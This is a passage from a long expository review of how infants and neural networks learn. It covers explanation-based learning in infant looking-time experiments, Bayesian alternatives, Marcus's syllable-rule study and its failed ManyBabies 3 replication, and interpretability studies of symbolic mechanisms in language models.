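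| False bottoms made all the covers equally shallow | Explaining the outcomes | No | Yes |

The second change works because young infants can tell that one thing is taller than another when the two are side by side, but can't remember an absolute height and compare it with something they see later. Without the comparison, no learner could have found the rule.

The false bottoms provide the best evidence for explanation-based learning in either study. Infants saw tall covers hide the object and short covers leave it showing, just as in the successful lessons. But each cover now had a floor near its opening, which the experimenter showed the infants by tipping the cover forward. A tall object can't fit into such a shallow space, so it made no sense that the tall cover hid it. The infants saw the same pattern but could no longer explain it, and they did not learn. The objection to the reversed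 boxes is also much less plausible here, because few nine-month-olds have had enough experience with shallow covers to contradict what they saw.

The result has other possible explanations. The false bottoms were odd and may have distracted infants from the covers' heights. If the infants took the shallow covers for a different kind of thing, they may have learned the pattern but not applied it to the new covers in the test. All of these failures also have a statistical problem. Failure means that infants showed no reliable difference in looking, which can happen in a small group even when some of the infants have learned. The comparison between groups is more informative than any one group's failure.

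### Rules that stay with one kind of event

Infants' rules, like EBG's, extend to new objects, but only within the same kind of event. Infants who have learned the height rule for covers apply it at once to new covers and new objects, but not to containers or tubes.

The resulting delays are long. Infants take height into account at about 3½ months when an object goes behind a screen, at 7½ months when it goes into a container, at 12 months when a cover goes over it and at 14½ months when it goes into a tube. The objects' appearance can't explain these differences. In one experiment, infants of 4½ months watched someone lower a tall object until it was almost out of sight. They looked longer when the container was short than when it was tall if the object went behind it, but not if the object went inside. In another experiment, the covers were the same containers turned upside down, and the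 tubes were containers without their bottoms.

Infants' knowledge of support has similar limits. In a study by Kristine Onishi, 13-month-olds could judge whether a stack of two boxes was stable, but not a stack of three. Karen Adolph found that infants who learn to be careful on steep slopes while crawling have to learn it again when they start walking.

These delays are a problem for an explanation-based theory. According to Baillargeon and colleagues, the basic principles that infants apply to objects are inborn and reduce to one, that objects persist as they are, including their size. This principle explains equally well why a tall object sticks out from behind a short screen and why it sticks out of a short container. A program with this principle in its domain theory could have derived all four rules without any examples.

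On this account, infants can apply the principle only to what they have recorded about an event, which at first is very little. They might record that an object is going into a container but not how tall either one is. They learn from examples which features to record for each kind of event, and they already know how to reason about those features.

Two findings support this answer. In one experiment, someone lowered a tall cover over a short object, then removed the cover to reveal an object as tall as the cover. Infants aged 11 months didn't react to the change, although they noticed it when the cover had stood in front of the object instead. In other experiments, infants saw the same object in two events in a row. If they recorded a feature of the object during the first event, they could use it in the second, where they would normally have ignored it. This let them notice an impossible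 outcome they would usually miss, without learning a new rule about that kind of event.

If this is right, infants use explanation to choose which features to consider, a choice that people made for the early programs. Mitchell's group had to decide which features to put in the description of a box, while an infant begins with almost none and adds one only after finding a reason for it. This should keep infants from learning rules from coincidences. An infant who happened to see green screens hide toys and red screens fail to hide them wouldn't adopt a rule about color, because nothing the infant knows could explain it. The height rules also wouldn't count as new knowledge by Dietterich's strict definition, since they follow from a principle that the infant had all along.

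The drawback is that infants have to learn the same thing several times, and experience seems to determine when they learn it each time. Infants often see a cup slide behind a teapot, which puts the two side by side, but adults usually lower things straight into containers, so infants can't compare the heights. They can easily compare widths whenever something goes into a container, and they learn about width in containers by about four months, well before height. Traces of this difference may last into adulthood. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect "core" mechanics* describes an experiment in which adults watched many moving rectangles at once. They noticed changes in width better than changes in height when the rectangles went into containers, but noticed both equally well when the rectangles went behind screens. Most never realized there were two kinds of event.

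### Whether looking can show that an infant explained something

All of this evidence depends on looking times, and children often do much worse when they have to act. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, turned looking-time experiments into search games for 153 two-year-olds. A ball dropped behind a screen, where a shelf would stop it. The children had seen the shelf go in, but they failed to search for the ball in the right place. Yet in looking-time experiments, infants of two and a half months seem to know that a barrier will stop a ball. *To have and to hold* describes similar failures with a ball that rolls behind a row of doors. Children kept reaching for the same door wherever the barrier was, which makes it hard to say whether younger infants "have" knowledge of solidity.

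Baillargeon replies that physical knowledge may not guide an infant's actions until it connects with the system that plans them. This is plausible for a baby who can barely reach, but less so for a two-year-old, who can open a door. A better reply may be that a search game requires the child to predict where the ball is, whereas a looking-time experiment shows the outcome in plain view and the infant needs only to react to something wrong with it.

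That reply also limits what we can conclude about the lopsided boxes. The infants noticed that a box should have fallen, but nobody asked them to put one down so that it would stay up, which would be a better test of whether they had learned a causal rule. The lessons did contain the right kind of data for learning such a rule, because the experimenter deliberately turned the same box around and changed nothing else.

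Even if infants have learned the new rule, their longer looks at the test event don't show how they learned it. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), who defend the method, write in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm* that such findings typically reveal little about how infants acquired an expectation. They also acknowledge that researchers often disagree about whether to interpret the same looks as signs of abstract expectations or more modestly. The case for explanation-based learning therefore also depends on changing the lessons and seeing which changes stop infants from learning. The false bottoms are the clearest example.

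Baillargeon and colleagues use "explanation" for a process that infants are no more aware of than the grammar they use to understand sentences. They propose that something in the infant's mind checks whether a regularity follows from what the infant already knows about objects, and discards the regularity if it doesn't. This doesn't require the infant to think about centers of gravity.

Experiments that measure exploration instead of looking time support the idea that explanations matter to infants. After seeing an object apparently pass through a solid wall, infants mostly chose to explore that object over a new one. Perez and Feigenson (2022) found that this extra interest disappeared once the infants had seen an explanation for the event. If infants were interested only because the event was unusual, the explanation shouldn't have mattered so much. These findings help explain why infants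 investigate, but they don't show that infants build a general rule from what they find.

The teaching experiments need independent replication. Those that Wang and Baillargeon and colleagues cite, on boxes, covers and other events, all come from Baillargeon, Wang and their collaborators. Several agree, which is some reassurance, but they share methods and assumptions. Another reason for caution is that a multi-laboratory study in 2026 failed to reproduce a famous looking-time result about syllable patterns. It would also help to separate the two kinds of learning more sharply than the false-bottom experiments do, by giving infants a strong, simple pattern that contradicts what they know about objects and testing whether they learn it anyway, as Wang did in 2019 with infants as young as 3½ months.

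## Infants and the impossible cover: pattern detection against explanation

Wang taught infants a pattern that was easy to detect but physically impossible. In each event, an experimenter stood a hollow cover beside a red cylinder 16 centimeters tall, lowered the cover over it and let go. When the cover was 18 centimeters tall, the bottom 10 centimeters of the cylinder stayed in view, but when the cover was only 6.5 centimeters tall, the cylinder disappeared completely. The infants saw three pairs of these events, always with the same two covers and cylinder.

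The cylinder was much longer than it looked. It went down through a hole in the stage floor, and a hidden assistant raised or lowered it while the cover was over its top. Sixteen college students who watched from an infant's eye level hardly noticed the movement. Before the lessons, the experimenter patted the cylinder to show the infants that it was rigid.

The infants then saw two test events, one with each cover, in which the cylinder disappeared completely. The short-cover event was impossible but fit the pattern, while the tall-cover event was ordinary but broke it. An infant who had only picked up the pattern should look longer at the tall-cover event. An infant who also looked for an explanation should notice that the covers differ in height and then get stuck, because a rigid cylinder can't fit under a cover less than half as tall. Without a rule, that infant would have no reason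 to look longer at either event, so if infants learn by explaining, the better reasoners should seem to have learned less.

Wang tried this with 16 infants aged about 3½ months and 16 aged about 6½ months. A second experiment gave 32 other infants the same lessons but left the cylinder partly visible under both covers in the test, so that the short cover now broke the pattern. If the infants in the first experiment had merely liked watching the tall cover, their preference should not have switched to the short one. The table gives average looking times in seconds:

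| Age | Cover that broke the pattern | Pattern-breaking event | Pattern-keeping event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ months | Tall | 38.7 | 27.7 |
| 6½ months | Tall | 21.6 | 21.8 |
| 3½ months | Short | 36.0 | 22.9 |
| 6½ months | Short | 21.1 | 23.6 |

In both experiments, the younger infants noticed the break and the older ones gave no sign of noticing it. The difference between the ages was itself statistically significant. The older infants probably didn't have trouble with patterns in general. Wang cites a study by Tummeltshammer and Amso in which infants of 6 and 10 months were sensitive to which colors went with which shapes.

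### Making the events explainable

If the older infants failed because they couldn't explain the events, they should succeed once an explanation is available. In the third experiment, one group first watched a hand press the cylinder down to 5 centimeters, and then the cylinder seemed to grow to 25 centimeters by itself. These infants then had the same lessons and test as in the first experiment. A cylinder that can shrink and grow could fit under the short cover and stick out from under the tall one. These infants looked longer when the pattern broke. So did a second group, who had physically possible lessons in which the tall cover hid the cylinder and the short one left part of it showing. Infants of this age could therefore follow a pattern in covering events and remember it until the test.

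The infants who saw the demonstration watched the lessons for slightly less time than the older infants in the first two experiments had, which suggests that it did not just make the cylinder more interesting. Wang concedes that their success is still ambiguous. They may have constructed a rough rule that the tall cover makes the cylinder grow, or they may have given up on explaining such a changeable object and just learned the pattern.

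The fourth experiment was designed to make the younger infants fail. Infants as young as 2½ months look longer at some impossible events, so it was puzzling that 3½-month-olds seemed untroubled by this one. Wang guessed that they couldn't keep track of the hand, the covers and the cylinder while also working out that height mattered. Before the lessons, one group therefore saw three blocks 4, 10 and 16 centimeters tall, and another saw three blocks of equal height. A similar display of unequal objects had helped eight-month-olds consider height in events with tubes.

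The younger infants still noticed the break in the pattern after the equal blocks, so the extra step hadn't tired them out, but they didn't notice it after the unequal blocks. A hint about the relevant feature made them do worse, which is hard to explain if they were only detecting patterns.

The last two experiments tested infants with a blue-and-yellow striped cylinder. The younger infants, who had learned the impossible pattern with the red cylinder, didn't apply it to the striped one. This might have been because the pattern was impossible, so the sixth experiment gave older infants the possible pattern. They didn't apply it to the striped cylinder either.

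| Age | Lessons | Pattern-breaking event | Pattern-keeping event | Looked longer at the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6½ months | Impossible, after the cylinder changed height | 28.5 | 21.1 | 13 of 16 |
| 6½ months | Possible | 26.7 | 19.3 | 12 of 16 |
| 3½ months | Impossible, after equal blocks | 40.0 | 28.1 | 12 of 16 |
| 3½ months | Impossible, after unequal blocks | 25.3 | 29.8 | 6 of 16 |
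| 3½ months | Impossible, then a striped cylinder | 32.9 | 37.1 | 6 of 16 |
| 6½ months | Possible, then a striped cylinder | 26.4 | 27.1 | 5 of 16 |

Wang attributes the last failure to a lack of confirmation, the third step in the infant version of explanation-based learning. The infants had a candidate rule but had seen it work with only one cylinder and one pair of covers. In the earlier cover experiments, nine-month-olds who saw several pairs of covers applied the rule to new objects.

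But those infants were also older. The difference between the infants tested on the red cylinder and those tested on the striped one is weak evidence too, since a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. What the infants learned was tied to the red cylinder whether it was an impossible pattern or a possible rule, so these two experiments can't distinguish a pattern from an explained rule. Wang points out that the infants may have learned only that they saw the cylinder with one particular cover and not with the other, without relating the heights at all.

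### Other reasons why the older infants might have failed

As in the earlier teaching experiments, the groups were small, and equal looking is only a null result. The older infants also looked less overall. A trial couldn't end until the infant had watched for 16 seconds, and the older infants averaged only about 22 seconds, which left little room for a difference. In the first experiment, the older infants watched fewer repetitions in each lesson, about 2.5 compared with 3.0 for the younger infants.

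Neither fact can fully explain the failure. The successful groups in the third experiment were the same age, saw even fewer repetitions (2.1 and 2.2) and looked at the pattern-keeping event for only 19 to 21 seconds. But Wang compared those groups with each other, not with the older infants who had failed. So the central claim, that infants learned because they could now explain the events, depends on comparing a clear result in one group with the lack of a clear result in another.

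Wang also compared the 32 older infants in the first two experiments with one another. The half who had kept up their attention from the first pair of lessons to the second did notice the break (25.1 seconds against 18.5), while the half whose attention had dropped did not. Wang suggests that the attentive infants had only detected the pattern, and that the others had lost interest because they couldn't find an explanation.

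This is possible, but infants usually look longer at impossible events. Wang replies that detecting a violation increases looking and that getting stuck on an explanation reduces it. Because the account includes both processes, it can explain either a rise or a fall in attention after the fact. The impossible event also increased interest in the solid-wall experiment that Perez and Feigenson describe, while infants who saw the wall stop the object generally ignored the object afterward. Perhaps infants who can only watch respond differently from infants who can pick the object up.

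Another account could explain most of the results without assuming that anything blocked learning. In the first two experiments, one test event broke the pattern and the other was impossible. An infant who had learned the pattern and noticed the impossibility would have a reason to look longer at each event, so the two effects could cancel out. Showing that the cylinder could change height would remove the impossibility and leave only the broken pattern. With the possible lessons, the same event was both impossible and pattern-breaking, so both effects would favor it. The unequal blocks would help younger infants notice the impossibility, and the two effects would begin to cancel out. This account would also explain why only 3 of the 16 inattentive older infants looked longer at the event that broke the pattern.

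The sixth experiment counts against this idea. The striped cylinder's disappearance under the short cover was impossible and also broke the pattern, yet the older infants did not look at it for longer. This is also a slight problem for Wang's account, because these infants had just had three pairs of lessons in which height determined the outcome. The results support the claim that infants' knowledge of objects affects how they respond to a regular pattern more strongly than the claim that this knowledge stops them from learning the pattern.

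### Priors in place of explanations

Bayesian models offer a rival account in which a learner weighs many possible causal rules by their priors and by how well they predict what happens. Gopnik and Wellman (2012) use such models to describe how children learn both specific causal claims and broader theories from statistics, their own actions and those of other people. Knowledge about objects affects the prior, so a rule doesn't have to pass a separate test of whether the learner can explain it. If an infant considers it extremely improbable that tall things fit under short covers, six lessons may not be enough to change that. Seeing the cylinder shrink and grow makes the pattern much more probable.

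Wang accepts that the older infants' difficulty could support this account, but finds it unclear how a Bayesian would explain the differences among them or the effect of the blocks on younger infants. Gopnik (2020) offers a partial answer in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*. No learner can compare every possible rule, so people, including young children, seem to generate a few somewhat at random and test those. Two infants of the same age might then consider different rules. Seeing unequal blocks could make an infant more likely to think of a rule about height. It's harder to see why thinking of an additional, improbable rule would make the infant lose track of a pattern that other infants noticed without that rule.

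Gopnik also argues that young learners search widely and adopt unusual ideas on little evidence, while older learners rely more on what they already know. That fits the order of Wang's two age groups, although Gopnik's argument is about childhood as a whole, not a three-month difference in infancy.

The Bayesian account has an advantage with rules that nobody could explain. *Toddlers Infer Higher-Order Relational Principles in Causal Learning* reports three experiments with children of 18 to 30 months. The children watched someone place pairs of blocks on a toy that played music. Some children saw matching pairs make it play, and others saw differing pairs make it play. After a few demonstrations, the children could choose the right kind of pair from new blocks and set off the music themselves. The color or shape of any one block didn't predict the music, so they had to learn a rule about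 the relation between two blocks.

Nothing a toddler knows about objects explains why matching blocks should produce music, so a learner that discarded every unexplained regularity would have discarded this one. To learn it, a Bayesian learner needs only a prior that allows relations such as "same" and "different" to be causes. The causal setting also seems to help. Goddu and Gopnik's *Toddlers and preschoolers use relational concepts to solve problems* describes a study in which preschoolers quickly learned relations such as "bigger than" when someone's action changed an object from one state to the other. Without a cause, they went back to matching objects that looked alike.

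A prior also needs a source. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) model a learner who builds causal rules from simple parts and saves useful rules as parts for later ones. They tested the model with "magic eggs" that changed the length of a stick. The correct rule was to multiply the number of segments in the stick by the number of stripes on the egg, then subtract the number of spots. Everyone saw the same six examples, but some people saw three that involved only stripes first, and others saw those three last.

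People who started with the stripes got 45% of new cases right, compared with 23% for the others, and 38% of them could state the rule, compared with 6%. Many who started with the harder examples invented complicated rules and stuck with them. The order wouldn't matter to a learner that considered every rule and applied Bayes' rule exactly, because the same six examples would lead to the same probabilities. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* argues that applying Bayes' rule directly is computationally intractable for tasks such as word learning and causal reasoning, so the mind must use some other mechanism. Explanation-based learning could be that mechanism, because an infant who builds an explanation gets a plausible rule without having to compare it with all the others.

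### Evidence that could separate the two theories

Basch and Wang (2024), in *Causal learning by infants and young children*, propose connecting the two theories. Both grew out of computer models, but researchers have applied explanation-based learning mainly to young infants and physical events, and Bayesian models mainly to older children and a wider range of subjects. Basch and Wang suggest studying everyday conversations, especially those where caregivers talk about causes or ask questions meant to teach. For example, a parent might ask why a tower fell, which draws attention to an outcome that needs explaining, or mention that the top block is heavy, which suggests a cause.

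If researchers assign one theory to infants and the other to older children, though, they won't find out which is right where the theories disagree, such as on the effect of repetition. If infants discard whatever they can't explain, older infants should never learn the impossible cover rule, however often they see it. If they are Bayesian learners, they should learn it eventually, and need fewer repetitions for a pattern that is merely odd than for one that is impossible. Three pairs of lessons are too few to tell which prediction is right.

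An arbitrary rule, such as the previous section's rule that green screens hide toys and red ones don't, could also test the two accounts. If infants saw the rule hold for screens and toys of many shapes, explanation-based learning predicts that they still wouldn't extend it to a new green screen, while Bayesian learning predicts that they would after enough examples. The toddlers' success with the musical toy favors the Bayesian prediction, but by 18 months children may have learned that gadgets often work in arbitrary ways, which would give them an explanation of sorts.

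Both tests would be easier to interpret if researchers recorded where infants look before the outcome. An infant who expects the bottom of the cylinder to stay visible may look there while the cover is still coming down, and that look can't be a reaction to an impossible outcome. Begus and Bonawitz (2024), in *Infants evaluate informativeness of evidence*, used predictive looking and brain rhythms to study infants' sensitivity to confounded causes, which are possible causes that fit the evidence equally well.

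Researchers would also have to estimate the infants' priors in an earlier experiment. If a Bayesian model assigns the impossible rule a prior of zero, the repetition test can't distinguish the model from explanation-based learning, because both predict that infants will never learn the rule.

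## Syllable patterns: do infants learn rules over variables?

Syllable patterns involve abstract rules, not causal ones. In "ga ti ga", the third syllable is the same as the first, but the first doesn't cause the third, so an explanation-based learner has no causal link to explain. The rule is still symbolic, because the variables in its form, ABA, can stand for any syllables, as in "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo". Gary Marcus took infants' apparent ability to learn such rules as evidence that the neural networks of the 1990s lacked something people have, and his later criticism of AI grew from that argument.

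In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues played two minutes of synthesized syllables to seven-month-olds. Some infants heard 16 different sequences of the form ABA, and others heard 16 of the form ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard both patterns in entirely new syllables while a light flashed beside the speaker. They looked at the light longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, by 40% on average in the first experiment.

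An infant who had learned only which syllables tend to follow which couldn't have done this, because "wo" and "fe" were new. But in the first experiment, the consonants in the ABA sequences tended to alternate in the same way during training and testing, so infants might have recognized that alternation. The second experiment removed this clue. The third replaced ABA with AAB, so infants couldn't succeed just by noticing whether a syllable came twice in a row.

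| Experiment | Patterns | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, better-matched sounds | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

The effect sizes come from *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger attempt to reproduce the result. An effect size here is the difference between the two average looking times divided by how much the times vary. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

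Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants have two ways of learning, one for statistics and one for rules. In this debate, "statistical learning" usually means tracking how often particular items occur together. In the broader sense used so far, learning the ABA pattern is statistical too, so the dispute is about what kinds of regularities a learner can represent and whether it can apply them to new items.

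### Why a network copies 1111 as 1110

Marcus (1998) had published the computational argument in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* a year before the infant study. Marcus expects a person who is told that 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8 to answer that 7 goes with 7. The rule "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones" fits the four pairs just as well, but gives 6.

*The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus's book on the subject, works through a binary version in the chapter *Relations between Variables*:

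```
Training:   1010 → 1010
            0100 → 0100
            1110 → 1110
            0000 → 0000
Test:       1111 → ?
```

The people Marcus asked said 1111. A simple neural network generally gave 1110.

The network has an input node and an output node for each digit, with a few hidden nodes between them. Training changes the weights, or strengths, of the connections. Back-propagation, the standard training method, follows this rule for each connection:

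```
change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving node × activity of the sending node
```

In every training example the last digit is 0, so the last input node is never active. The product is therefore always 0, and the connections from that node never change. The last output node is only trained to produce 0. Its connections are adjusted using its own errors, not those of the other output nodes, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't teach the network to copy the fourth. The output nodes share the hidden nodes, but the network must learn each output node's connections to them separately.

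Such a network can copy new even numbers. Marcus calls this generalizing within the training space, and odd numbers lie outside that space.

Training the last node on another task doesn't help. Marcus trained a network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. An extra input node indicated whether to invert or copy. He then trained the network to copy, using only numbers that ended in 0. It still couldn't copy 1111, even though it had practiced many times with a final 1 while inverting.

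The same thing happens with words. A simple recurrent network, designed by the psychologist Jeffrey Elman, predicts the next word of a sentence and feeds its previous internal state back in as memory. Marcus trained one on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", then gave it "a blicket is a". People would continue with "blicket", but the network didn't, even after Marcus had trained it on other sentences containing that word. It also failed the infants' task. After training on ABA sequences, it couldn't predict that "wo" would follow "wo fe".

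Marcus argues that some neural networks fail to learn rules they could represent. If a single node represents a whole number by how active it is, one connection with a weight of 1 copies any number. A network with a node for each digit can also copy every number if someone sets its weights correctly, but back-propagation doesn't find those weights from examples in which one digit never varies. Marcus also accepts that 1110 is a mathematically legitimate answer, since a final 1 never occurred in training, so the network and the person differ in their inductive biases.

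Later work supports this narrower reading. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) reran the task with the numbers from 0 to 31, training on even numbers and testing on odd ones. A simple network failed, but a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, succeeded. So did a method that first turned the digits into a single number. Unlike the simple network, both designs build in the assumption that what holds for one digit holds for the others.

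People may also have an unfair advantage over networks. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that a network's input and output are separate spaces, so there need not be one obvious way to match them up. A person who sees two rows of four digits assumes that the columns correspond. If someone scrambled the output columns and replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, people would probably have trouble with the untested column too.

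### The replies from connectionists

Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, responded with at least nine models of the infant result in less than a year, by Marcus's count.

Elman suggested representing each word by a pattern of activity across many nodes instead of giving it a node of its own, so that a new word would be a new combination of familiar parts. Marcus objected that overlapping patterns create ambiguity. Suppose the codes for four words are 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101. If the network needs to predict that either the first or the fourth may come next, it activates all four nodes, just as it would for the second or third. Elman's network often has to predict several possible words at once. Encoding syllables by their sound features wouldn't have solved the infants' task either, because the new syllables in the second and third experiments differed in features that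 hadn't varied during training, such as whether a consonant was voiced.

Christiansen and Curtin added a node for word boundaries. Their network predicted boundaries better in sequences with the unfamiliar pattern, and they proposed that infants look longer when boundaries are easier to find. Marcus replied that this would work only if infants detected the boundaries in the test but not in the training, although the gaps between syllables were 250 milliseconds in both. He also noted that they had reported no statistical test of their main result.

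Altmann and Dienes came closer to the infant result with a recurrent network in which some weights stayed fixed during the test. Shastri and Chang simulated the result with a network in which the node for a variable and the node for its current value are active in the same rhythm. Marcus was disputing the claim that networks make variables unnecessary, so he did not object to this kind of model, which has variables.

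This changes the question from whether a network can learn the pattern to how it does so. It could also make Marcus's position impossible to refute, if every network that succeeds counts as having had variables all along. We therefore need a test other than success, and Marcus offered one with five requirements. The system must keep variables distinct from their values, represent relations between variables, attach a value to a variable, apply an operation to any value, and learn such relations from examples. Researchers can look for most of these inside a network, but few had the tools to do so in 1999.

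### Thirty laboratories repeat the experiment

During the modelers' debate, other psychologists kept testing whether infants learned the patterns at all. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled the results of 63 experiments on a total of 1,318 infants. The average effect size was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40), much smaller than the effect found in 1999 but still above zero. Infants did better with speech than with tones or shapes, apparently because speech meant something to them. They also did fairly well with pictures of dogs and faces.

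Journals may have published the successes and left out the failures. Rabagliati and colleagues checked for this by looking at the p-values of the significant results. If there were no real effect, these should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, but they clustered near 0. So at least some of the experiments probably found a real effect. The check doesn't show which ones, and it doesn't correct the average for missing failures.

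ManyBabies 3, published in September 2026, avoided the problem because a journal accepted its design and analysis plan before the laboratories collected data. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, who had 33 main languages among them, and Visser and colleagues analyzed data from 650 of them. As in 1999, each infant heard two minutes of ABA or ABB sequences and then both patterns in new syllables.

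The infants showed no preference. According to the main statistical model, they looked at the unfamiliar pattern between 2% less and 3% more than at the familiar one. Simulations before the study had suggested that even 400 infants would be enough to detect an effect size of 0.1 about 93% of the time.

Visser and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 30, meaning that the data were about 30 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. That number is hard to interpret because the analysis treated all effect sizes, however large, as equally likely in advance, which favors "no effect". The narrow range of 2% less to 3% more is better evidence.

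Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant effect (one laboratory contributed two samples). That sample had 15 infants, and we would expect one or two such results by chance among 31 samples. But each of the other 30 results is weak evidence against an effect, because most of those samples had too few infants to detect an effect of 0.25 reliably, so the combined result is better evidence than the individual ones.

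The infants were paying attention during the test. Their looking times fell from over seven seconds on the first trial to about five on the last, as they normally do when infants get used to something. Age, testing method and exposure to several languages did not affect the result. Neither did doubling the training to four minutes, which one laboratory did by accident.

The new syllables probably don't explain why ManyBabies 3 found no effect. Visser and colleagues used recordings of a natural voice, evened out the pitch and length, and chose sounds that are common across languages, whereas the original syllables were synthetic and included some distinctively English sounds. But an earlier study by Geambaşu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ManyBabies 3, used the original syllables and procedure with 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories and also found no effect. Neither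 study, however, tested a large group of English-learning infants with the original recordings. The closest match in ManyBabies 3 was a group of 19, who also showed no effect.

Filling the gap might restore confidence in the 1999 result, but it would add little support for the theory that infants learn rules over variables. A rule over variables should apply to any syllables that infants can tell apart. If infants succeed only with certain recordings, they are probably responding to something more specific than the rule.

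The new result also conflicts with the meta-analysis's findings on speech, which had looked the strongest. Visser and colleagues point to research showing that meta-analyses tend to find larger effects than preregistered studies by many laboratories. Publication bias could explain much of the difference. The experiments with dogs and faces may still have found a real effect, since ManyBabies 3 didn't repeat them.

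### What is left of Marcus's argument

ManyBabies 3 undermines the claim that infants readily learn an ABA rule from two minutes of speech and apply it to new syllables, which was the best-known evidence that people can manipulate variables before they can talk. It doesn't prove that infants can't learn such rules, because they might learn the pattern and still find both test sequences equally interesting. Two follow-up projects are looking for signs of learning in pupil size and brain activity.

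The argument about networks doesn't depend on how infants behave, because it rests on the fact that the weight change for an inactive node is zero. Marcus's other evidence about people comes mostly from older speakers. For example, someone who hears the invented verb "outgorbachev" can form "outgorbacheving", and someone who has just learned that a gerenuk is an animal can infer that its babies are gerenuks. Toddlers' success with the musical toy, which required them to tell matching blocks from differing ones, doesn't depend on the infant results either.

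But the result does weaken Marcus's case against Elman's network as a model of infants. Marcus wrote that learning each node separately is a weakness only where people or animals generalize freely. If seven-month-olds don't generalize from these syllables, a network that fails the task is a better model of them than one that succeeds. Some of the models connectionists built in reply may have reproduced an ability that infants don't have.

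### Symbol-like mechanisms in language models

Today's language models can complete such patterns, and researchers can now look inside them to see how. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Like other current language models, it is a transformer, a network whose "attention heads" carry information from one position in a text to another. They found three kinds of heads working in sequence:

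1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, replace each token (a word or part of a word) with an abstract variable, based on how it relates to the other tokens. In "wo fe wo", they would mark the last "wo" as an A because it matches the first.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work out which variable comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the token that this variable currently stands for and predict it.

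This comes close to meeting Marcus's requirements. The model keeps variables separate from their values, finds a pattern in the variables, and then looks up the value. Marcus seems to have been largely right about what a successful network has to contain, at least for this model. But the model developed these mechanisms as it learned to predict text, without anyone building them in, which is more than his critique of back-propagation would have led us to expect.

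In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the infants' two patterns. Each problem gave one complete example and the first two tokens of another, such as "ga ti ga wo fe", and the network had to supply the last token.

They tested whether a network was using abstract roles by changing its internal activity directly. They measured its average activity at the third token for ABA examples and for ABB examples. Then, on a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average from that activity and added the ABB average, without changing the tokens. A network that relies on roles should now answer "fe" instead of "wo". Like gluing the barometer's needle, this is an intervention, so it can show that the role affects the answer and doesn't merely accompany it.

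The share of answers that switched depended on how varied the training had been:

| What varied | Little variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

With 100 tokens and two rules, the networks still solved new problems of the usual kind, apparently by a statistical shortcut. After much longer training, they used abstract roles instead.

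Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each token played only one role, so that "ga" might always be an A and "ti" always a B, and then swapped the roles in the test. Networks trained on 100 tokens failed, although they had done almost perfectly before the swap. Networks trained on larger vocabularies succeeded, including a plain multilayer network without attention heads, the type Marcus had criticized. Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the design of the network.

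This result counts against Marcus's strongest statement, that networks trained by back-propagation never transfer a relation like "same as" from one node to another. However, the plain network represented its inputs and outputs differently from Marcus's. Marcus gave each word separate input and output nodes, with nothing to connect the two. Li and Webb's networks gave each token a single learned code, a list of numbers, and used it both at every input position and to read off the answer. A network with such codes can learn to copy whatever code is in a certain position, much as the convolutional network could treat all digits alike. None of Li and Webb's modified designs removed the shared codes, so their experiments can't rule out that these codes were essential.

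The swap test also used only tokens that had appeared in training. A closer equivalent of Marcus's 1111 would be a token the network had never seen in any role.

The small networks reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama3-70B. To apply the rule, they stored the two tokens of the unfinished sequence in separate parts of their internal activity, then rotated that activity to move the correct token into the part that determines the network's output. Webb is an author of both studies, so it would be useful for other groups to look for the same mechanisms.

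The infants in the 1999 study heard only 16 different sequences, while Li and Webb's networks needed about 100,000 training examples before the role switch worked every time. Once trained, a network could pick the right rule from a single example, but in most of the experiments it had only two rules to choose from.

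## Networks trained on orbits and videos: do they learn the physical law?

Unlike syllable patterns, the regularities in orbits and falling boxes come from a physical law. A network could predict them by learning the law, or by learning something narrower that gives the same answers on its training data. Astronomers have had both kinds of knowledge. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples.

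Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what kind of knowledge a network gets from orbits. (A foundation model is a network trained on a large amount of data and then adapted to other tasks.) They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. It predicted very well, even for new solar systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stay put.

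### Five formulas for gravity

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

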